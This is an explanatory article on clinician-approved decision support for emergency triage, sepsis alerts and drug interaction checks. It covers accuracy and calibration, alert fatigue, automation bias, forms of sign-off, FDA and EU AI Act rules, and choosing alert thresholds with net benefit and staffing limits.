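# AI decision support that a clinician must approve: triage ranking, risk alerts and drug interaction checks

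## What these tools do and where the clinician comes in

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice to help them make decisions about a particular patient. Hospitals use it for many purposes, from vaccination reminders to lists of treatment options. Three kinds inform decisions where a mistake can do serious harm within hours or days. Triage ranking orders waiting patients by urgency, risk alerts warn that a patient may be deteriorating, and drug interaction checks compare a new prescription with the patient's other drugs.

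In triage ranking, risk alerts and drug interaction checks, the software makes a suggestion, which a nurse, doctor or pharmacist accepts, changes or rejects before it affects care. This step is called sign-off. Hospitals, vendors and regulators rely on it as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, but it does not always work.

### One patient, three tools

Suppose a 74-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin for an irregular heartbeat comes to an emergency department with a fever and painful urination. A triage nurse has to decide how long he can safely wait. Many US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* explains that level 1 is for patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention and level 5 is for those whose treatment can safely wait.

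A ranking tool suggests the triage level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that three US emergency departments installed. It uses information the nurse already collects: age, sex, how the patient arrived, the main complaint, known medical problems and five vital signs. From these it estimates the probability of each of three outcomes: death in the hospital or need for intensive care, emergency surgery, and hospital admission. If either of the first two probabilities passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, based on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a plain-language explanation, and the nurse may assign that level or a different one.

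The level affects where patients are treated as well as how soon. Patients at levels 1 and 2 get priority for immediate evaluation. Those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area where staff can treat them without a bed, and those at level 3 tend to wait longer.

Say the nurse assigns level 3, and the doctors later admit the man with a urinary infection. On the ward, he could develop sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a tool that warns of sepsis, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. According to the clearance summary (FDA, 2026), the device draws on 115 items in the electronic record, including laboratory results, vital signs, medications and past illnesses, and updates its prediction within an hour of new data. Doctors and nurses see a single flag in the record, "Sepsis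 Risk High", and can open a summary of the factors that may have contributed. They are not supposed to diagnose or rule out sepsis on the flag alone.

Clinicians' options for responding to such a warning vary by product. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a hospital that used another sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). When doctors there received an alert, they could confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information came in. Nurses had their own assessment to fill in on the same page but could not order treatment from it.

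A few days later the man is well enough to go home on tablets. His doctor picks trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin and so raises the risk of bleeding. An interaction checker compares the new order with the drugs already on his list and shows a warning that names both drugs. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives examples of checkers that use patient information and either current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources.

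The doctor sees the warning while ordering, and a pharmacist may see it again on review. Either can arrange a different antibiotic, or keep this one and add blood tests. The doctor can also override the warning, which means dismissing it and going ahead with the order, unless it is a hard stop, which the person placing the order cannot dismiss. Overriding can be reasonable, for example when the doctor has already booked the blood tests.

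Drug interaction checking is the most familiar of the three tools. A systematic review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, describes it as ubiquitous but variable in accuracy and relevance, and its effect on patients as unproven.

### Rules, risk scores and language models

Vendors sell three quite different technologies as decision support, and a buyer should find out early which one is on offer.

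The oldest kind of tool is the fixed rule. A person writes down a condition, and the software applies it to every patient in the same way. Most interaction checkers and many sepsis alerts work like this. For sepsis, English hospitals mostly use NEWS2, a score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and *Prevalence of electronic screening for sepsis in National Health Service acute hospitals* reports that a total of 5 is the usual trigger for a review. Before TREWS, the hospital that Henry and colleagues studied also used a rule, which displayed a pop-up whenever a patient met two criteria for an inflammatory response (a fever and a fast pulse are enough) and had one sign of organ dysfunction. Anyone can check why a rule like that fired, but it takes no account of anything its writers left out. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood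 test after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

To build a machine-learned risk score, developers give a program many past records, along with what happened to each patient. The program finds the combinations of measurements that went with the outcome, so nobody writes the condition by hand. The TREWS developers used five years of data from three hospitals. The program then gives each new patient a score, and an alert fires when the score passes a threshold.

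The two can look the same to the clinicians using them. All the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed preferred TREWS to the old rule. Most could not explain how its logic differed, and some assumed that it also checked measurements against fixed limits, but this did not stop them from using it.

The difference between rules and learned models matters more when something goes wrong. Clinicians can trace the logic of a rule, but a learned model relies on statistical patterns that are often hard to interpret (Karraz and Shahin, 2026, *MDEF-AI*). It can also learn the wrong thing without anyone noticing. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used score, reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, that figure fell to 53% when evaluators used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors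 order when they already suspect a serious infection. Much of what the model had learned to detect was the doctors' existing suspicion, so those predictions were of little use to them.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest of the three. They take in free text, such as a doctor's notes, and answer in sentences. This helps with prescribing problems that a list of drug pairs would miss, such as one that may only show up in a remark about the patient's kidneys. Their answers vary more than a rule's. When Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave a model the same cases repeatedly, its answers stayed close in meaning but varied in wording. In triage, Hong, Crowder and colleagues, in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, reviewed 40 studies and found that conventional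 machine learning scored urgency consistently, while generative models were faster but tended to overtriage, ranking patients as more urgent than their condition warranted. Undertriage, the opposite error, is usually more dangerous for the patient. For prescriptions, *Performance of large language models in prescription review* recommends using general-purpose models only as a first screen for straightforward errors and leaving the final decision to the pharmacist.

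Results for language models also go out of date quickly. Ong and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that current models far outperform, so their scores are a poor guide to what a hospital could buy today. Their comparison of a pharmacist working with and without a language model's help will stay useful for longer.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Four measures appear in almost every vendor's brochure and every trial. Counts for three of them are available from the validation study of the sepsis device that FDA cleared in April 2026, which covered 7,732 stays at four hospitals. Software screened out the stays with no sign of infection and organ dysfunction, and physicians reviewed the rest to decide which patients had sepsis. A stay with sepsis counts as flagged only if the device flagged it within 24 hours of onset.

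| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 784 | 969 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 6,715 | 6,763 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 | 7,732 |

The tool flagged 185 of 233 true cases, a sensitivity of 79.4%. It left 6,715 of 7,499 patients without the condition unflagged, a specificity of 89.5%. The summary calls these measures positive and negative percent agreement because deciding who truly had the condition was itself a judgment. The study's target was for the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 80%, but it was 74.2%. FDA cleared the device based on its overall performance.

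A nurse who sees a flag needs to know how likely the patient is to have sepsis, which neither number measures. The positive predictive value (PPV) does, because it is the share of alerts that turn out to be true cases. Of the 969 stays with a flag, 185 (19%) involved sepsis. But a patient can set off several flags, and clinicians have to deal with each one. Of the 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. The PPV is low because only about 3% of these stays involved sepsis, not because the tool is especially bad. When a condition is that rare, even a modest rate of false alarms among patients without it produces many more false alerts than true ones.

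Accuracy is also a nearly worthless selling point when the outcome is rare. The device classified 89% of stays correctly, but a device that never flagged anybody would have scored 97%.

The fourth measure is calibration, which is how well predicted risks match observed rates. If a tool gives a hundred patients a 10% risk of needing intensive care, about ten of them should need it. Calibration cannot be calculated from the table, which records only whether a flag appeared. A tool can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, because doubling every predicted risk leaves the order unchanged. Poor calibration would do no harm if someone only wanted to know whom to see first, but it would do a good deal of harm in a triage tool like the one Levin and colleagues describe, where fixed thresholds turn probabilities into levels and inflated risks would put patients in the wrong ones.

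### Two opposite ways for approval to fail

Because eight or nine in every ten flags are wrong, clinicians may stop taking them seriously. Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by exposure to too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of fatigue, but a nurse who examines the patient behind each of nine sepsis flags and correctly dismisses eight is not fatigued. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which was based solely on the number of alerts. They propose measuring a sustained drop in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, though nobody has yet validated that measure.

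*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The warnings were mostly not getting through, but the figure does not show how much of this was due to fatigue, workload, or a sound judgment that the model was poor.

FDA defines automation bias as the propensity to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. It divides the bias into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt came). Triage and sepsis tools are meant for urgent decisions, where FDA expects automation bias to get worse because the clinician has no time to weigh other information.

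The commission error can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but the experimenters made 12 of the next 40 wrong. On those 12, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The setting was artificial, so these percentages should not be applied to a hospital ward, but they do show that expertise alone is not enough protection.

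Omissions are harder to catch. In the table above, 48 septic stays had no flag in the relevant window. Sepsis was less common in the unflagged row, at 0.7% of stays against 3% overall, but a missing flag does not rule it out. Karraz and Shahin argue that the more clinicians trust a tool, the more they will take the absence of a flag as reassurance, and that the resulting harm will go unrecorded because the incident report will show what the clinician missed without mentioning the software. This is a hypothesis, and they don't measure how often it happens, but the mechanism is plausible enough to plan for.

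Clinicians can rely on a tool too little or too much, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. If a hospital cuts false alarms until most alerts are worth heeding, staff will trust the alerts more and be more likely to follow a wrong one. Training staff to be suspicious instead will lead them to dismiss good warnings along with bad ones. The same doctor may well make both mistakes in one shift, dismissing a valid warfarin warning and later accepting a wrong triage level.

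Combining a clinician with a tool also does not guarantee a better result than either alone. In a study that epocrates summarizes, Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement. Results for prescribing errors were more hopeful. In the study by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists identified 46% of the problems planted in test cases when working alone and 61% when working with the language model. With only six pharmacists, the differences between working alone, working with the model and using the model alone were not statistically significant. For one type of problem, wrong dosage, pharmacists' accuracy fell from 52% to 43% when they used the model.

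For a yes-or-no decision where all errors are equally serious, two conditions must hold for a clinician's approval to make the combined decision better than the clinician or the tool alone. When overruling the tool, the clinician must be right more often than wrong; otherwise the hospital would do better to follow the tool every time. When the tool changes the clinician's mind, the change must be for the better more often than for the worse, or the clinician would do better without the tool.

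## Choosing the form of sign-off and meeting the rules

Whether clinicians overrule a tool at the right moments depends partly on how its output is presented for approval. A sepsis prediction, for example, can appear as a colored flag in a corner of the record, which staff can easily miss, or as a box that covers the screen, which they can easily come to hate. Hospitals often have some choice of design. The choice also matters for regulation, because US and EU rules both put weight on a clinician's ability to review what the software suggests.

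### From a quiet flag to an automatic call

The table below lists six forms of sign-off, roughly in order of force. The second column deserves the most attention because people often do nothing on a busy shift.

| Form | If the clinician does nothing | Time it takes | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display (a score or flag in the record) | Care goes on as if the tool were not there | Seconds, when someone looks | Staff miss the flag, or take its absence as reassurance |
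| Suggested value the clinician may change | A pre-filled value stands; an empty field stays empty | Almost none to agree, more to disagree | Accepting a wrong value |
| Interruptive alert (stops work until answered) | The order or task waits | Seconds per alert, plus the lost train of thought | Alert fatigue |
| Alert needing a written reason | The order or task waits | Longer, because someone has to type or pick a reason | Fatigue, and reasons written only to get past the box |
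| Hard stop | The order never goes through | Minutes or more, to change the order or find someone who can release it | Delayed treatment and workarounds |
| Automatic notification of another team | The other team responds anyway | Little for the treating clinician, a call or visit for the other team | Fatigue in the second team, and ward staff who wait for its call |

Software can either fill in a suggested value or show it beside an empty field, and the two look alike in a sales demonstration. Suppose a triage tool wrongly suggests level 4 for the feverish 74-year-old on warfarin. If the software fills in the level and a colleague calls the nurse away before the nurse checks it, he can join the queue as a level 4 without anyone having decided that he should. If the field starts empty, somebody has to enter a level. The nurse may still copy the suggestion without thinking, but leaving the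 field untouched no longer counts as approval. This adds one click, which is justified when a wrong value could hurt someone.

Interruptive alerts get attention at first, but less as alert fatigue sets in. Poorly designed decision support also adds to mental load and slows the system down, according to *Evaluation of a clinical decision support design guideline*.

Even brief reviews add up when there are many alerts. In the validation study of the Bayesian Health sepsis device, 221 of 1,895 flags were correct. If each flag interrupted a clinician who then spent two minutes on the patient's record, the reviews would take 63 hours, or about 17 minutes for each correct flag. That may be worthwhile to catch sepsis. But if clinicians also had to spend 30 seconds writing an explanation for dismissing each of the 1,674 wrong flags, that would add another 14 hours. The two minutes and 30 seconds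 are guesses, and a hospital should replace them with its own timings before it chooses a form of sign-off.

Asking for a written reason for disagreeing also makes tired clinicians lean towards agreeing, whether or not the tool is right, because writing a sentence takes more effort than clicking once to agree. The hospital should collect these reasons only if somebody will read them. They can help identify alerts that need fixing, for example when clinicians have entered "already treated" a hundred times for the same alert.

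A hard stop makes sense only when almost no patient could need the blocked order and someone can lift the block at any hour. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole does not qualify, because overriding the interaction warning can be reasonable. A randomized trial of a near-hard stop on this pair ended early after the stop delayed treatment.

Unlike the other five forms of sign-off, automatic notification does not wait for the treating clinician. The software contacts a pharmacist or a rapid response team (critical care staff who come to deteriorating patients on the wards), and whoever takes the call signs off instead. This suits a hospital most worried about unanswered warnings, provided the pharmacy or rapid response team has the staff to respond.

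Two questions help in choosing among the six forms: what happens to the patient if nobody responds, and what happens if everybody follows a wrong output. The mildest form that still gets a response is usually the right one. Blocking orders would be indefensible if the tool is wrong eight or nine times in ten, but a passive flag is useless if nobody opens the page it appears on.

### Which tools US law treats as devices

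In the United States, a tool that counts as a medical device is subject to FDA oversight, which often means review before it goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of that category. FDA explains how it reads the exemption in its guidance of January 29, 2026, which replaced a version issued on January 6. The guidance is not binding, but vendors plan around it. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

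1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment. One blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results, drug labels and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
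4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

Criterion 4 is the closest US law comes to describing sign-off. To meet it, FDA recommends that vendors name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm and on what data. The output should also give the clinician information about the particular patient, including any expected data that are missing. In one of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and nobody has to act on it urgently, but it is still a device because clinicians cannot see which inputs it used, how independent the test data were, or which variables drove the recommendation. A hospital could use these recommendations as a checklist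 when buying any tool, whether or not it is a device.

Applied to an interaction checker and two versions of a heart risk score, the criteria give three different answers.

| | Interaction warning from drug labels | Score for future cardiovascular events | Same score for the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met | Met |
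| 3. Supports, does not direct | Met | Not clearly met, but FDA does not intend to enforce | Not met |
| 4. Basis open to review | Met, if the vendor shows the sources | Met, if the vendor explains the score | Not met, because too little time |
| Result | Not a device | No enforcement for now | Device |

Drug interaction warnings are simple to classify because FDA lists them among its examples of non-device functions. A hard stop might be harder to classify, since blocking an order looks a lot like directing the prescriber's judgment. None of FDA's examples covers a hard stop, so a vendor that sells one should be able to explain why it still meets Criterion 3.

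The cardiovascular score uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a heart hormone. It produces one specific output, which would normally be a problem under Criterion 3. But under what FDA calls enforcement discretion, the agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other requirement. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, FDA does not explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

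If the same score predicts the next 24 hours instead, it becomes a device. FDA gives no reason in that example, but its reading of Criterion 4 offers one, which is that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. The enforcement discretion applies only if the score meets every other requirement, so a score that fails Criterion 4 no longer qualifies.

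That reasoning seems largely sound, since a nurse with a full waiting room cannot work through 115 inputs, however clearly the vendor lists them. It also means that most risk alerts are devices. FDA lists software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a professional as a device, and says that a tool that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings fails all four criteria. Making the alert gentler does not change its status. The Bayesian Health device shows only a flag and a summary, and it still went through clearance. The guidance has no example of a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department. Because nurses have to assign triage levels quickly, the same reasoning suggests that such a tool is a device, and a buyer should get the vendor's position in writing.

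The line between urgent and non-urgent remains vague. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it considers software that makes 24-hour cardiovascular predictions a device. A vendor whose tool predicts readmission within a week cannot be sure how FDA would treat it.

### Whether the 2026 guidance puts innovation first

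FDA's commissioner presented the January 6 version as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, and they agree that the agency used to be too strict with low-risk software. But they object that FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment, and they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. The 2022 guidance treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which failed Criterion 3. FDA dropped that statement from the new version without adding that such scores pass, and it remains free to withdraw its discretion later.

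Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, are more worried about generative AI. They expect many tools that suggest diagnoses to reach clinics without FDA vetting, including some that would probably have needed it before. They think making an output explainable is not enough, because researchers still do not know how much information to give a doctor, when, or in what format.

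*5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), from another law firm, Covington, argues that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift because FDA kept many of its existing policies. This is mostly right for the tools at issue here, since sepsis and deterioration alerts are still devices. The January 29 revision was a minor correction that deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions under Criterion 3, and the guidance's examples still treat urgent tools as devices.

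The criticism is stronger for slower risk scores and for software that recommends a single treatment, such as one antibiotic. If FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for a product, a hospital may be the first organization outside the vendor to check it. The hospital should ask for a validation study in patients like its own, and it should not assume that the product is low-risk because FDA hasn't reviewed it.

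Language models raise a distinct problem under Criterion 4. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that clinicians cannot inspect the real basis of a model's answer, which lies in the probabilities it assigns to each successive piece of text. Any explanation the model offers is simply more output, and the sources it cites may be invented or may not support the claim. The first objection probably sets a stricter standard than the law does, since FDA asks for a plain-language account of the method and its testing, not a trace of every calculation. The problem with sources matters more in practice, because a pharmacist who checks a language model's advice has to open and read the cited source, and the hospital has to allow time for that.

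### What the EU asks for

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop or sell a system, and deployers, such as hospitals, who use it. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build safeguards into the product, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

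Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and notice when it isn't working properly. They must be free to disregard or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all, and they need a way to stop it safely. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations for a human decision, as all three kinds of tool here do.

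These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a tool can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through medical device law. Under Article 6(1), a device is high-risk if it is an AI system, or has one as a safety component, and needs an outside conformity assessment. *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective* explains that the EU's Medical Device Regulation widened the definition of a device to cover decision support, and that software in Class II or above needs approval from a notified body, an independent organization that assesses products before sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into those classes.

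The second is Annex III, a list of high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching police, firefighters and ambulances, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this point to software that prioritizes patients in an emergency department without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis. If the triage software is a medical device that meets the conditions of Article 6(1), the draft classes it as high-risk under that article instead. Most machine-learned triage tools will probably count as medical devices, because estimating each patient's chance of dying or needing intensive care looks more like clinical assessment than queue management.

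The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk under Article 6(1). A triage program or machine-learned sepsis alert that runs on its own can itself be a medical device, and then the 2028 date applies. The labels "stand-alone" and "embedded", which people sometimes use for the two dates, are therefore misleading here.

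The EU and the United States regulate drug interaction checkers differently. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) cites *Snitem and Philips France*, a 2017 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that software that uses a patient's data to detect interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device. The AI Act may still not apply to a checker that uses a conventional list of drug pairs, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people. That exclusion would not cover a checker built on a language model.

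Some tools that hospitals use in late 2028 may not comply with Article 14. A provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a final deadline of August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a public hospital should check whether it counts as a public authority. The amending Regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2, 2027, where device law already gives equal protection. In those cases, the Commission may limit several duties for Article 6(1) systems, including those in Article 14. A hospital that wants the protections of Article 14 should therefore write them into the contract.

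The amendments also softened the AI literacy duty, which already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Whether a duty to review leads to review

A law can require that review be possible without ensuring that it happens. Under US law, the vendor must intend the software to enable independent review, and a product can meet that test even if every doctor who uses it approves its output without checking it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable people to stay aware of automation bias, but people can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for triage levels.

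Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the causes of automation bias do not match the way the Act splits responsibility between providers and deployers. A vendor can display an on-screen warning about over-reliance, but it does not decide how many patients each nurse sees in an hour. Regulators will also struggle to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards are still lacking for judging when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognized automation bias.

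The European Commission seems to accept that human approval can be a formality. Under the employment section of its draft guidelines, an AI system "makes" a decision if the person who formally takes it relies significantly on the system's output. The draft also classifies software that flags life-threatening emergency calls as high-risk, even though a human call-taker makes the final decision. A vendor therefore cannot take a triage tool out of the high-risk class just by adding an approval button.

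The way clinicians use real tools also gives little reason to treat a click on the button as evidence of review. Staff left most of the Epic model's alerts unacknowledged, even though they were supposed to review them, and the radiologists who went along with wrong mammogram ratings were free to disagree. A hospital therefore has to look for signs of review in its own records. Khan and Saeed include timestamps, user interactions and overrides among the things a high-risk medical system should log. If a nurse approves a suggestion one second after it appears, nobody reviewed it, but a long pause may only mean that the nurse was interrupted.

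A hospital can learn more from acceptance rates by comparing them with the tool's known error rate. Suppose an audit finds that a triage tool suggests the wrong level for 100 of every 1,000 patients, and that nurses change 20 of every 1,000 suggestions. Even if all 20 changes corrected errors, nurses still approved 80 wrong levels.

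## Setting the threshold for an alert

Hospitals can often choose the score at which an alert fires, which partly determines how many wrong outputs clinicians have to catch. A lower threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alerts. Choosing a threshold only for its high sensitivity can backfire, because an alert helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and frequent false alerts can make that less likely.

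### One tool at two settings

This table uses invented figures for a hospital with 1,000 admissions, 40 of them with sepsis, and a tool that it can run at either of two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| True alerts | 32 | 26 |
| False alerts | 96 | 48 |
| PPV | 25% | 35% |
| Share of alerts staff act on (assumed) | 60% | 90% |
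| Septic patients caught through an alert | 19 | 23 |

If staff acted on every alert, the low threshold would catch six more septic patients than the high one. But it produces 128 alerts, three in four of them false, compared with 74 at the high threshold. If staff act on 60% of alerts at the low threshold and 90% at the high one, the high threshold catches more sepsis.

The result depends on the assumed response rates. The high threshold catches more patients only if its response rate is more than 1.23 times the low threshold's (32 divided by 26). A hospital where staff would act on 85% of alerts at the low threshold and 95% at the high one should keep the low threshold, which would catch 27 septic patients instead of 25.

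Workload alone can produce a 60% response rate. A team with time for 77 reviews can review only 60% of 128 alerts, but it could review all of them if there were only 74.

The example also assumes that staff skip true and false alerts equally often, and good clinicians probably don't. If they skipped mostly false ones, they could act on 60% of alerts and still reach 28 of the 32 septic patients, and the low threshold would again be the better choice. A hospital therefore needs to know how often staff respond when the patient turns out to have sepsis, not just the overall share of alerts they acknowledge.

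### Weighing false alerts against missed cases

Counting only the patients caught treats false alerts as free. In fact, each one that staff act on means an examination, probably a blood test, and perhaps antibiotics that the patient did not need. Net benefit puts true and false alerts on a single scale. Vickers and colleagues introduced the method in 2006, according to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, which gives the formula:

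Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, and n the number of patients. The term p is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* describes it as the probability of disease at which a decision maker would be indifferent between intervening and not.

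Choosing the threshold p means deciding how much worse a missed case is than a needless intervention. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. In that case, the patient should have the procedure only if the risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. At a p of 10%, p/(1 − p) is one ninth, so a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alert.

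If staff act on every alert, the low threshold has a net benefit of 32/1,000 − (96/1,000 × 1/9) = 0.0213, equivalent to catching 21.3 septic patients per 1,000 admissions with no false alerts. The table gives the same calculation for both thresholds, before and after applying the assumed response rates.

| Net benefit per 1,000 admissions, p = 10% | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Staff act on every alert | 21.3 | 20.7 |
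| Staff act on 60% (low) or 90% (high) | 12.8 | 18.6 |

If response rates are ignored, the two settings are almost equally good. Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 54 alerts, of which six are true, so the extra alerts have a PPV of only 11%. They are barely worth adding if acting is worthwhile at a risk of 10%. If acting is worthwhile only at a risk of 15% or more, the high threshold is better even if clinicians respond perfectly to every alert. A vendor who quotes a PPV of 25% for the low threshold is averaging the extra alerts with the better ones, so a buyer should ask for the PPV of the extra alerts alone.

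With the response rates included, the high threshold does clearly better. The gap may be even wider in practice, because the formula leaves out the interruption caused by alerts that staff dismiss.

A tool should also beat two strategies that need no software: treating nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and treating everybody. In the example, treating all 1,000 patients for sepsis has a net benefit of −66.7. A tool beats zero only if its PPV is higher than p, which is quick to check when a brochure gives the PPV.

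The right risk threshold, p, depends on what the clinician has to do when the alert fires. A risk of a few percent may justify having a nurse repeat a set of vital signs, but starting strong antibiotics requires a higher risk. The clinicians who will respond to the alerts should agree on p before they see the tool's results. If they cannot agree, they can use a decision curve to compare net benefit across a range of values for p. Often one setting is better across the whole range.

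*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures. Those it rates as essential include a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, a calibration plot and the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. AUC, which vendors like to quote, summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so it does not show how the tool performs at the one the hospital will use.

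With a well-calibrated tool, the hospital could set the threshold at p, but many scores do not allow this. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, gives a score from 0 to 100 that is not an absolute probability (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). A score of 10 does not mean a 10% risk, so the hospital has to work out from its own records which score corresponds to that risk.

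### Fitting the alerts to the staff available

Net benefit does not account for how many patients staff have time to see. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) add this limit in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. They simulated a sepsis alert using records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, where one physician assistant covers about 200 patients per shift and can check only some of them. A clinician they worked with estimated that the physician assistant would check a given patient 10% of the time without an alert and 60% of the time with one.

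The best threshold depended on the assistant's workload. When time was short, flagging the 8% of patients with the highest Epic scores, or 16 people, worked best. Flagging many more would have filled the shift with low-risk patients and left less time for those who needed treatment. With time for 60 checks, the formula gives 80 patients to flag, because a stricter threshold would leave the assistant with nothing to do for part of the shift. With a fixed threshold that flagged the top 20% or 40% regardless of staffing, the assistant reached up to 40% fewer septic patients in time than with the best threshold. Making up that loss by hiring would take about 67% more staff capacity.

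The 10% and 60% are estimates, and the simulation keeps them fixed however many alerts fire. Real staff would probably respond less as alerts increase, so the penalty for flagging too many patients may be larger than 40%.

Capacity can also change which tool is best. In the same simulation, when the assistant could check between 10 and 30 patients, a model with an AUC of 0.806 found up to 22.8% more septic patients than the Epic model, which had an AUC of 0.826. The model with the lower AUC did better at the thresholds a busy assistant would use.

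The best score for predicting deterioration can depend on how many alerts staff can handle and how low a positive predictive value (PPV) they will accept. Edelson (2024) compared early warning scores in 362,926 stays at seven Connecticut hospitals and found that NEWS outperformed both its successor, NEWS2, and the proprietary Rothman Index. *Partial VOROS* (2025) reanalyzed the results with limits on alert volume and PPV. NEWS was best only when staff could respond to more than 5% of cases. Below that, NEWS2 was best if they required a high PPV, and the Rothman Index caught more deteriorating patients if they accepted a lower one.

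A hospital should use its staffing figures when it chooses a threshold. If it has half as many people available at night, the best threshold may well be different then. A patient who sets off an alert at noon might not set one off at 3 a.m., and a hospital that finds this hard to defend should consider adding night staff.

### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

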